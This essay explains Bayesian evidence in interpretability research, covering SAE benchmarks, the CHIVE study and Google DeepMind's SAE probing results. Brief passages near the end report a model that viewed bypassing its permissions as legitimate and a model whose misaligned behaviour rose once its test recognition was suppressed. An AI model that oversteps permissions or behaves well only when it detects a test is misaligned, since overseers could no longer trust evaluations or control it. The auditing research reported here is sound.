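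If the standard error had been 2, the same 4 points would have been much stronger evidence. H's prediction would be three standard errors away and the alternative's two, for a ratio of about 0.08. Even with the toy success included, H would fall to 11.5%. For these two hypotheses the formula simplifies to

likelihood ratio = exp(10 × (result − 5) / standard error²)

Any result below 5 points counts against H, and the standard error determines how much.

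A measured gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2 fits neither a true gain of 10 points nor no gain well, which suggests a third hypothesis, a small real effect. Leaving the toy test aside, suppose the researcher had given 40% to a gain of 10 points, 40% to no gain and 20% to a gain of 5. The precise test would change these to 2%, 23% and 75%. With only the first two hypotheses and even odds, the researcher would have been 92% confident that the method adds nothing, and might have dropped a method that probably helps a little. The imprecise test would have left the three at 32%, 42% and 26%, not far from where they started.

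### Clean results that would have appeared anyway

Nobody doubts the toy result in this case, but it is weak evidence that the method is useful in large models. More seeds would make the researcher more confident that the method works on toy networks, but the update about large models is limited by how often a method that is useless in them would still work on toy networks.

| Probability of toy success if the method adds nothing in large models | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 50% |
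|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 51% |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 95% |

Success on a toy task can be worthless or nearly decisive as evidence, depending on how likely a useless method would be to succeed too. Researchers can improve a small experiment by choosing a task on which a useless method would probably fail, and they can check their choice by running simple baselines.

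Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe what can happen without such baselines. SAEs at first looked promising for detecting misleading correlations in data, spotting poor-quality datasets and training probes that use several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs then achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that this happened repeatedly, although they had wanted SAEs to do better. The SAE results were real, but they were about as likely whether or not SAEs offered any special advantage, so they were weak evidence of one.

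### Why failure has to count too

If a success would raise confidence in H, a failure has to lower it. In the invented case, the method had a 77.5% chance of working on toy networks, averaged over the two hypotheses. Success raises H to 61.3%. Failure would have had a probability of 0.05 under H and 0.4 otherwise, a ratio of 0.125, and would have lowered H to 11.1%. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, the two posteriors average out to the starting point:

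0.775 × 61.3% + 0.225 × 11.1% = 50%

This holds for any experiment, because the probability of H is the probability that H is true and the test succeeds plus the probability that H is true and the test fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, calls it *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. His example comes from a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches in the seventeenth century. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. If both outcomes count in favour of a claim, neither can be evidence for it.

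An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by counting one method's success on a toy network as evidence, then dismissing another method's failure on the same task because toy networks are too simple to matter. If failure on the task has a likelihood ratio of 1, success must have a ratio of 1 too.

An expected success raises the probability of H by 11 points, while a surprising failure lowers it by 39, so an inexpensive toy test can be a good way to discard bad ideas. This depends on the 0.95 chance of success on toy networks if H is true. Some methods may need the crowded features of a large model to show any advantage, and for them that chance might be only 0.65. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.35/0.4, or about 0.9, and would be a poor reason to give up on the method.

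### Ten seeds are not ten pieces of evidence

If the researcher repeats the toy experiment with ten seeds and the method works every time, the results are weaker evidence for H than ten independent successes would be. The runs share a toy task, just as ten seeds of one model organism share a construction. If that task suits the method for reasons that have nothing to do with large models, it does so under every seed. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.58 to get odds of 99 to 1 therefore overstates the evidence for H.

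The right calculation asks whether the method works on this task at all. Suppose that if it does, each seed succeeds 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10% of the time. One successful seed then has a ratio of

(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.86/0.58 ≈ 1.48

Further successes bring the ratio closer to 1.58 but never above it. The extra seeds are worth running if the first result is in doubt, but after that a new kind of task is worth more. If a second toy task had the same probabilities and nothing in common with the first, success on both would give a ratio of 2.5 and raise H to 71%.

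The philosopher François Claveau discusses a definition on which evidence is more varied when its parts share fewer reasons for being unreliable. When the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, another group, ICARUS, could check the claim with a different detector. Both groups used the same neutrino beam from CERN, so a problem with the beam could have misled both, but a fault in one detector could not. Similarly, if two interpretability teams analyse the same published network with separate code, their agreement helps rule out a coding error, but not the possibility that the result is peculiar to that network.

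*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2017) explores cases in which more varied evidence fails to confirm a hypothesis more strongly. For example, consistent results from one source can be a reason to trust that source. But this matters most when we are mainly unsure whether the source is reliable, and with toy networks we usually doubt whether a reliable result is evidence about a different kind of model.

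Multiplying the 1.6 by the 0.76 is valid only if the two tests don't share hidden faults. If the researcher scored both with the same program, and it had a bug that favoured the new method, the combined evidence would be weaker than it looks.

### The best of many noisy results

A researcher who thinks most methods add little shouldn't take a measured gain at face value. Suppose the true gains of methods like this one average zero in large models, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both the true gains and the errors follow normal curves, the best estimate of this method's gain is

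measured gain × 5² / (5² + standard error²)

Pulling a noisy result towards the average in this way is called shrinkage. With a standard error of 6, the researcher should keep 41% of the measured gain, so 4 points becomes 1.6. With a standard error of 2, the researcher should keep 86%, which gives 3.4.

Shrinkage matters most when researchers pick the best of many results, because of the winner's curse. Suppose they test 16 versions of a method that does nothing, each with an independent error of 6 points. The largest of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will show an average gain of about 10.6 points. This gain is entirely noise, yet it is slightly larger than H predicted.

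If the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best version will show a gain of about 13.8 points on average, but its true gain will average about 5.7, or 41% of that. Shrinkage already corrects for picking the best of 16 versions, so the researcher doesn't need a second correction. This works only if the assumed spread of true gains is about right, but the 16 results can help estimate it. If their variance is 61 and the error variance is 36, the variance of the true gains is about 25.

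Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. In a study planned in advance, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In another set of runs, they compared each winning rewrite with the average of the rewrites it beat. With 16 questions in the set, the winner's advantage on unseen questions was 1% to 51% of its advantage on the questions used to select it, depending on the model and task.

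A system can estimate much of the necessary shrinkage from its own logs. In one check with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. Testing the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection also removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

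Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they report their best-scoring analysis, and choosing which toy task to report also distorts a likelihood ratio. If a researcher tries three unrelated toy tasks and reports one that worked, a method that adds nothing in large models has a 94% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.4³). Under H the chance is almost 100%. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.07, and a reader who doesn't know about the other two tasks can't see this drop.

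Even with a single test, reporting the result only when it looks good can exaggerate the effect. Hu and Tang calculate the size of this error for a change whose true harm equals one standard error. If the standard error is 6 points, such a change lowers the success rate by 6 points. It will show a gain in about 16% of tests, and in those tests the measured effect will be about 9 points too high on average.

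### Reading an unclear result

A gain of 4 points with a standard error of 6 is only weak evidence against H, but researchers often report it as "no significant improvement", which is easy to read as a negative result. A gain has to reach nearly 12 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and if H were true, the measured gain would fall short of that 62% of the time. Someone who abandons the method at this point is treating a fall in the probability of H from 61% to 55% as a refutation. Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires a test precise enough to rule out the effects that would matter.

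The opposite error is to dismiss the result as uninformative. A ratio of 0.76 is weak evidence, but several such ratios multiplied together can be strong. If five separate large models each gave a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 6, and H applied equally to all of them, the combined ratio would be 0.76⁵, or about 0.25. With the toy success included, the probability of H would fall to about 28%. None of the five results would be significant by itself, and a researcher who dismissed each one would still put H at 61%. Nanda describes combining scattered, inconclusive evidence as a distinct skill that the exploratory stage of a project often requires.

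### Blaming the experiment

Researchers can also protect H by blaming the setup. They may say that they chose the wrong layer, that the code had a bug, or that the model didn't have the behaviour they were looking for. Such replies are sometimes right, because every experiment also relies on assumptions about the equipment and the conditions. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows that either the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

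Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes how probability theory divides the blame. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. If *p* is the probability of H before the test, and *q* is the probability that the experiment is sound if H is true, then after a failure

probability of H = *p* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

The formula assumes that the failure rules out only the possibility that H is true and the experiment is sound. In the invented case, the failure would be a precise test on a large model in which the method clearly adds nothing. The probability of H was 61% after the toy success.

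| Trust in the experiment beforehand | Probability of H after a clear failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 95% | 7% |

Blaming the experiment is therefore reasonable if the researcher already had little confidence in it, but then a success would have been less convincing too. Even so, each failure should lower the probability of H, because it multiplies the odds of H by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the researcher's trust in the experiment. With 80% trust, one failure lowers H from 61% to 24%, and a second failure in an unrelated experiment lowers it to 6%. A researcher who explains away each failure separately and goes back to 61% every time ignores their combined evidence against H.

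Trust in the experiment has to fall as well, from 80% to 61% in the middle row. The failure rules out the possibility that H is true and the experiment was sound, so the remaining 24% for H comes entirely from cases where the experiment was faulty. Someone who still believes in the method must therefore think the experiment was faulty, and should be able to suggest where to look for the fault.

A failed prediction lowers confidence in some theories much less. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) analyses a nineteenth-century case in which the Moon seemed to be speeding up more than Newton's theory allowed. The prediction also assumed that effects such as tidal friction did not noticeably change the Earth's rotation. Dorling supposes that an astronomer initially gave the theory a 90% probability of being true and the assumption 60%. The conflict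 lowers these probabilities to 89.7% and about 0.3%.

Newton's theory stays probable because its rivals did no better at explaining the speeding-up. Dorling estimates that theories able to explain it made up only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to Newton's rivals. If every rival had predicted the speeding-up, the same calculation would lower the probability of Newton's theory to 78%. An interpretability method is rarely protected in this way, because its main rival is the hypothesis that the method adds nothing, which predicts the failure.

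Philosophers dispute how much these calculations achieve. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard version, which Dorling uses, begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers his own version. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, objects that reconstructing a scientist's degrees of belief doesn't help to find out which assumption is false. Her objection is a good reason not to stop at the calculation, because two researchers who trust an experiment to different degrees can both follow the formula and still disagree. They can only settle the matter by testing the excuse.

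Astronomy has a case of each kind. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams blamed an unknown planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Observers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity eventually explained the anomaly. Both planets were reasonable guesses, and astronomers could only find out which one existed by looking for them.

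Researchers have tested an excuse of this kind for SAEs. SAE features had performed poorly at steering a model towards a chosen concept on a benchmark called AxBench. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that this was partly because of how the features were chosen. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at which texts activate it, but a feature that detects a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature once while the model read a neutral phrase, and measured whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. Removing features that failed this check roughly doubled their measure of steering success, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

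This was a fair reply, because it named a specific fault that the researchers could measure and correct, and the random comparison could have shown it was wrong. Correcting that fault doesn't account for the whole improvement on AxBench, though. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the benchmark had reported a steering score of 0.19, and Arad and colleagues reached 0.55. They already scored 0.29 without removing any features, so something else in their setup had also helped. Prompting the model instead scored 1.08. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) supports the general point with a different way of choosing features, which improved steering in all three models it tested, though the relative gain was smallest in the largest model.

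Psychologists tested a similar excuse and found that it did not hold up. After many published findings did not replicate, critics said some replications had used small samples and ignored expert advice. *Replications of replications* (Center for Open Science, 2020) reports that 171 researchers took ten of the disputed studies, revised the replication procedures with expert reviewers, and ran both the earlier and the revised versions in several laboratories. The total samples were typically more than 16 times larger than those in the original studies. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the earlier replication procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones.

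For these ten studies, better procedures made almost no difference. One of the researchers cautions that expert advice may have been unlikely to improve findings that had already failed once, so the result doesn't rule out that expertise sometimes matters. But it does show that an excuse can sound convincing before anyone tests it, since the critics' complaints were specific and came partly from the scientists who had run the original studies.

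### Hypotheses nobody listed

These calculations compare only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Nanda advises researchers who are exploring a new problem to keep most of their probability on something they haven't thought of yet. Bayes' rule helps little here, because nobody can say how likely a result was under an unknown hypothesis. One warning sign is a result that fits every listed hypothesis badly, such as 4 points with a standard error of 2 when the predictions were 0 and 10. With a standard error of 6, the same result fits both predictions fairly well, so noise can hide that a hypothesis is missing.

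John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* that a missing hypothesis is the normal situation. He once worked for a startup that tested changes to its sign-up pages, such as the order of two screens. The team took the results as evidence about what users cared about. Later he found that the servers slowed down badly during busy periods and that many users gave up waiting. Some of the largest effects had come from changes that happened to hide the delay. (He says he made up the exact figures in the story, but that delay mattered far more than anything else they had found.)

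The same thing can happen to a clean result in interpretability. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may have detected only the traces of narrow training that Minder and colleagues described. This possibility makes a tool that would be useless on target models more likely to succeed, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A researcher who hasn't thought of it will overestimate the evidence even if the arithmetic is correct.

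Wentworth is especially critical of experiments designed to answer one yes-or-no question, because their results rarely reveal what else might be going on. He recommends measuring many things at once, and retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about an experimenter who wanted rats to choose a door by its position in a corridor. The rats kept going back to the door where the food had been. Repainting the doors, masking the smell of food and covering the corridor made no difference. The experimenter finally found that the rats recognised the place by the sound of the floor, and solved the problem by laying the corridor in sand.

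He also argues that researchers who understand an experiment well enough to be sure what it measures can usually predict the result, and so learn nothing from it. This is true of a student physics exercise, but not as a general rule. Magnusson and colleagues knew what benchmark accuracy measured in their small language models, but still had to run the experiments to learn how often the small models' results identified the better training data.

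Measuring more things also produces more chance findings, as one reader of Wentworth's essay objects and as the salmon study shows. Extra measurements are therefore safer for generating hypotheses than for supporting them. If the researcher in the invented case notices that the method gains 15 points on one type of hidden behaviour and nothing on the others, that is a good reason to run a new test on that type, but the 15-point estimate needs to be shrunk like any other result picked for being the largest.

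## When a null result counts against a method

The hypothetical method in the last section gained 4 points with a standard error of 6, so the test was too imprecise to justify dropping the method. A null result, in which a test detects no effect, counts strongly against a method only if it rules out an effect large enough to be useful.

### Ruling out a useful gain

Suppose a tool has to raise the success rate of audits by 3 points to justify its cost, so the smallest effect of interest is 3. A test finds a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1. The 90% confidence interval is

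0.5 ± 1.645 × 1 = −1.1 to 2.1

The whole interval lies below 3, so the researcher can rule out a useful gain. With a standard error of 4, the interval would run from −6.1 to 7.1, and the same estimate of 0.5 points could come from a very useful tool, a useless one or a harmful one. Neither result is statistically significant, so a paper that reported only that would hide the difference between them.

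Statisticians call the 3-point limit an equivalence bound. They often use a pair of bounds, here −3 and 3, and treat the tool as equivalent to no tool if the interval fits between them. Someone deciding whether to adopt the tool needs only the upper bound. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so if the true gain were 3 points or more, the interval would fall entirely below 3 at most 5% of the time. A gain can also be real but too small to matter, as when a gain of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.5 gives an interval of 0.7 to 2.3, which is above 0 but below 3.

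Ruling out a useful gain takes a precise test. If the tool adds nothing, a test has an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of δ only if its standard error is at most δ/2.5, where 2.5 is roughly the sum of 1.645 for the interval and 0.84 for the power. To rule out a gain of 3 points, the standard error can be at most 1.2 points. A researcher whose standard error is 4 points would need about eleven times as many independent runs to reach that.

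### Checking that the test can detect success

Precision doesn't help if the test can't detect a success. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a case where they know the effect is present. If an investigator scores no better even when given the right answer, the problem is the scoring, not the tool.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied this check to SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin could then build a perfect SAE, which contained the 4,096 most frequent features and output their exact values.

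One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score worse. A new SAE design that scores no higher on this test may therefore still be an improvement.

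Chanin also scored one unchanged SAE with five seeds to find how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The minimum was 0.008 for a probing test with 113 datasets, but 0.086 for spurious correlation removal with 500 features removed. Finding no difference between two SAEs on the second test therefore doesn't rule out a gain of 0.05. The problem is worse for similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between them that were clearly larger than chance would explain, and four of those 7 measured only how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

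### A test on behaviours nobody planted

Several interpretability tools have helped auditors find behaviours trained into model organisms. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme tested whether such tools also help explain behaviours that nobody planted. They call their procedure CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits.

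Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 30 responses were sampled for each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.

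An investigator agent then edited the prompt, sampled new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 response in 30. Showing the function without the rest of the program made almost no difference. Each experiment supplied a claim that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted the claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15, and left out cases in between. The right answers therefore came from measurements and didn't depend on anyone's explanation being correct. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

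A separate model, the predictor, read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool that reads the target model's activations: an activation oracle, an SAE with written descriptions of its features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in words. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because all three had worked in earlier audits of fine-tuned models.

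The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
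| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. When the team varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call for Opus, the change from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero.

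An interval that includes zero doesn't by itself rule out a useful gain. Another AUROC comparison in the study, on 1,497 claims, had an interval from −0.021 to +0.020, which gives a rough idea of what size of gain the study could rule out. If the intervals for the tools were about as wide, gains of more than about 0.025 are unlikely. A gain of that size would be a small part of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, although a perfect score may be impossible because the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without trying them.

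Some evidence suggests that better predictions were possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On a larger set of claims, before quality filtering, these models beat Opus, which was given the transcript, by 0.015 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.027) and 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044). The test can therefore detect small improvements. This is only a partial positive control, because it doesn't show that the missing information was in the activations. In another experiment, a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did, so the training probably taught general patterns of behaviour rather than access to internal states.

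The team also tried hard to make the tools work. They rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They trained additional activation oracles for Qwen. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token, in case the predictor had been choosing the wrong ones. None of this produced a gain, so poor use of the tools is a less likely explanation for the result.

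### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder mostly pushed Opus towards answering that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

In one case where the autoencoder helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that a reminder of what a chatbot does wouldn't change the recommendation. In another case, a user asked what goals people on the streaming site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's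 descriptions were about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had treated xqc as a famous streamer and that changing the default wouldn't matter.

Karvonen and colleagues think model organisms are easier to audit because the planted behaviour leaves something out of place. For example, a "Taboo" model's secret word can appear in its activations without appearing in the conversation, so an auditor can look for words that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has, but the predictor lacks the connection between that cause and the behaviour. The autoencoder's output stated this connection for only 3 of the 479 true claims the team examined.

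Weaker clues were common. The autoencoder's output contained some support for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, enough for an AUROC of 0.60, so the tool would have looked useful if the baseline had been guessing. But adding these clues to predictions made from the transcript raised AUROC by only 0.001, because they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

These findings don't show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. If the problem is the tools, training them on CHIVE's data might help.

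### What the result means for practical use

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. One card concluded that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues argue that their result neither validates nor invalidates such uses. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated than those in the study, and models may represent them more clearly. The claims are often about what a model believed, not what caused its behaviour. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising.

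These are good reasons not to treat the result as a refutation. The test also favoured the transcript, because every claim concerned an edit to text the predictor could see. Tools may have more to add when a motive does not appear in the transcript.

The test also excluded interventions on activations, since changing the model would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where such an intervention was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The CHIVE result isn't evidence against this kind of intervention.

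But "neither validates nor invalidates" is too neutral for tools that only read activations. A tool that reliably revealed why models act as they do would probably have helped at least a little with these simpler cases. The null result therefore has a likelihood ratio below 1 and should lower confidence in causal claims based on such tools. Claims about a model's beliefs are not entirely separate from these causal claims. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a model's belief that its bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that belief.

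They recommend treating causal claims based on tool output as suggestive evidence and, where possible, checking them with interventions. They also acknowledge that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the tool contributed.

Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, both models named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models.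 Still, because the models could often guess the causes from the descriptions alone, the cases are weaker evidence for the tool than they first appear.

### Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results that changed their team's plans. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared sparse probes, which could use only one or a few SAE features, with a baseline linear probe that could use the whole activation. The team expected the sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because these probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

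The unfamiliar prompts included new datasets, new jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to get past a model's refusals), and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for the text in capital letters. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAE probes had almost no room to beat the linear probe, but they could have matched it.

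The original SAEs might have failed because they had not been trained on chatbot responses, so the team retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both approaches helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 AUROC lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAEs were therefore discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

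SAEs did help the team debug the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

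After this project, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority in favor of other topics, including model comparisons and model organisms. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have justified this. Other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and SAEs had beaten good baselines in only a few cases, mostly in niche settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, clear successes should have been easier to find. This is a sensible way to combine individually weak results, although several of them may share a cause, such as flaws in the SAEs available at the time.

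The Google DeepMind team later shifted more broadly from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on tasks with measurable results, starting with the simplest methods. It regrets spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how much accuracy a useful SAE needed. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things researchers hadn't thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the work the field had put into them.

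### What the SAE results count against

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who later supervised the CHIVE study, objected that the probing experiment didn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

This objection is serious because the experiment had no positive control for the SAE. Nobody can build a perfect SAE for a language model and check that its probes succeed. Smith and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Perhaps "harmful intent" is a human category that doesn't correspond to any small set of the model's concepts.

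Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about. He added that the size of the gap still counted against them. Both arguments can be right, because the result is good evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful requests but weaker evidence about whether their features match the model's concepts.

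Marks also argued that some of these failures should lower confidence in interpretability more generally. If an ordinary classifier performs a task well enough, researchers have less need to understand the model's internals for that task, whichever tool they might have used. He counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier when nobody examines the direction it finds.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more generally that measuring performance on tasks will crowd out the aim of understanding models. That is a real risk if a task can be solved without understanding the model. But some tasks require predictions that depend on understanding. Google DeepMind's examples include predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, much as CHIVE does.

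### SAE features compared with plain neurons

Marks's objection applies less to a benchmark that directly tests whether features represent a step in a model's computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with plain neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation.

Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. A researcher picks the features that supposedly represent the carried 1 and replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the choice is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted result. Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to select neurons and SAE features, so the selection method favored neither. They also tested a supervised method that learns new directions for the step being studied.

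The table shows average scores across layers for arithmetic and for simple multiple-choice questions, where the model was supposed to find the position of the right answer and then its letter.

| Model and step | Supervised directions | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 79 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer letter | 95 | 89 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 78 | 57 | 56 |
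| Llama 3.1 8B, answer letter | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, carried 1 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carried 1 | 52 | 52 | 41 |

With two further tasks included, the benchmark has 16 such comparisons for these models. SAE features averaged lower than neurons in 14, tied in one and led by one point in one. Some of the differences are small, and SAE features occasionally did better at the best layer. In Gemma, for example, they scored 70 for a city's continent, while neurons scored 65.

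The supervised method is a positive control. Its score of 79 for the answer position in Gemma shows that the activations contain a usable representation of that step, so the SAE's 48 counts against the SAE. Every method scored at chance for the carried 1 in Gemma. The model may add without carrying, or none of the methods may be able to find the step, so that result is not evidence against SAEs in particular.

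Later work suggests that poor training is part of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but the low figures make it plausible that SAEs failed on practical tasks partly because they had not learned the right features, a problem that a better design might correct.

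## Deciding in advance which results would change a research direction

People who wanted to drop SAEs and people who wanted to build better ones could both find support in the same poor results. Researchers can avoid some of this argument by writing down, before a run, what they will do after each possible result.

### Decision tables

Take the auditing tool from the previous section, which has to raise the success rate by 3 points to justify its cost. The researcher plans to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gain, and writes this table before starting:

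| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The investigator fails even when given the right answer | Repair the scoring and disregard the run |
| The whole interval is above 3 points | Move on to a harder test |
| The whole interval is below 3 points | Drop the tool |
| The interval includes 3 points | Double the number of test cases once, and drop the tool if the result is still unclear |

The last row is easy to leave out, and without it a researcher who likes the tool can treat every unclear result as a reason to carry on. The tool may still be useful after two unclear results, but the researcher drops it then because they decided in advance how much effort to put into testing it.

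The researcher can also work out how often the run would end in that row. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval includes 3 whenever the measured gain is between about 1.4 and 4.6. This happens 9% of the time whether the tool adds 0 points or 6. With a standard error of 4 points, it happens 81% of the time in both cases, so the run would probably be inconclusive.

If every row has the same action, the run can't guide the decision. A team that has already promised to release a tool might write "continue" in all four rows. The run may still be worth doing to find bugs or to tell users what to expect, but the team shouldn't present it as a test of whether to continue.

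### What a test is worth

Even a run that could change the decision may cost more than it is worth. Suppose a project needs another 12 weeks of work, success would be worth as much as 40 weeks, and the chance of success is 30%. Without a test, continuing has an expected value of

0.3 × 40 − 12 = 0 weeks

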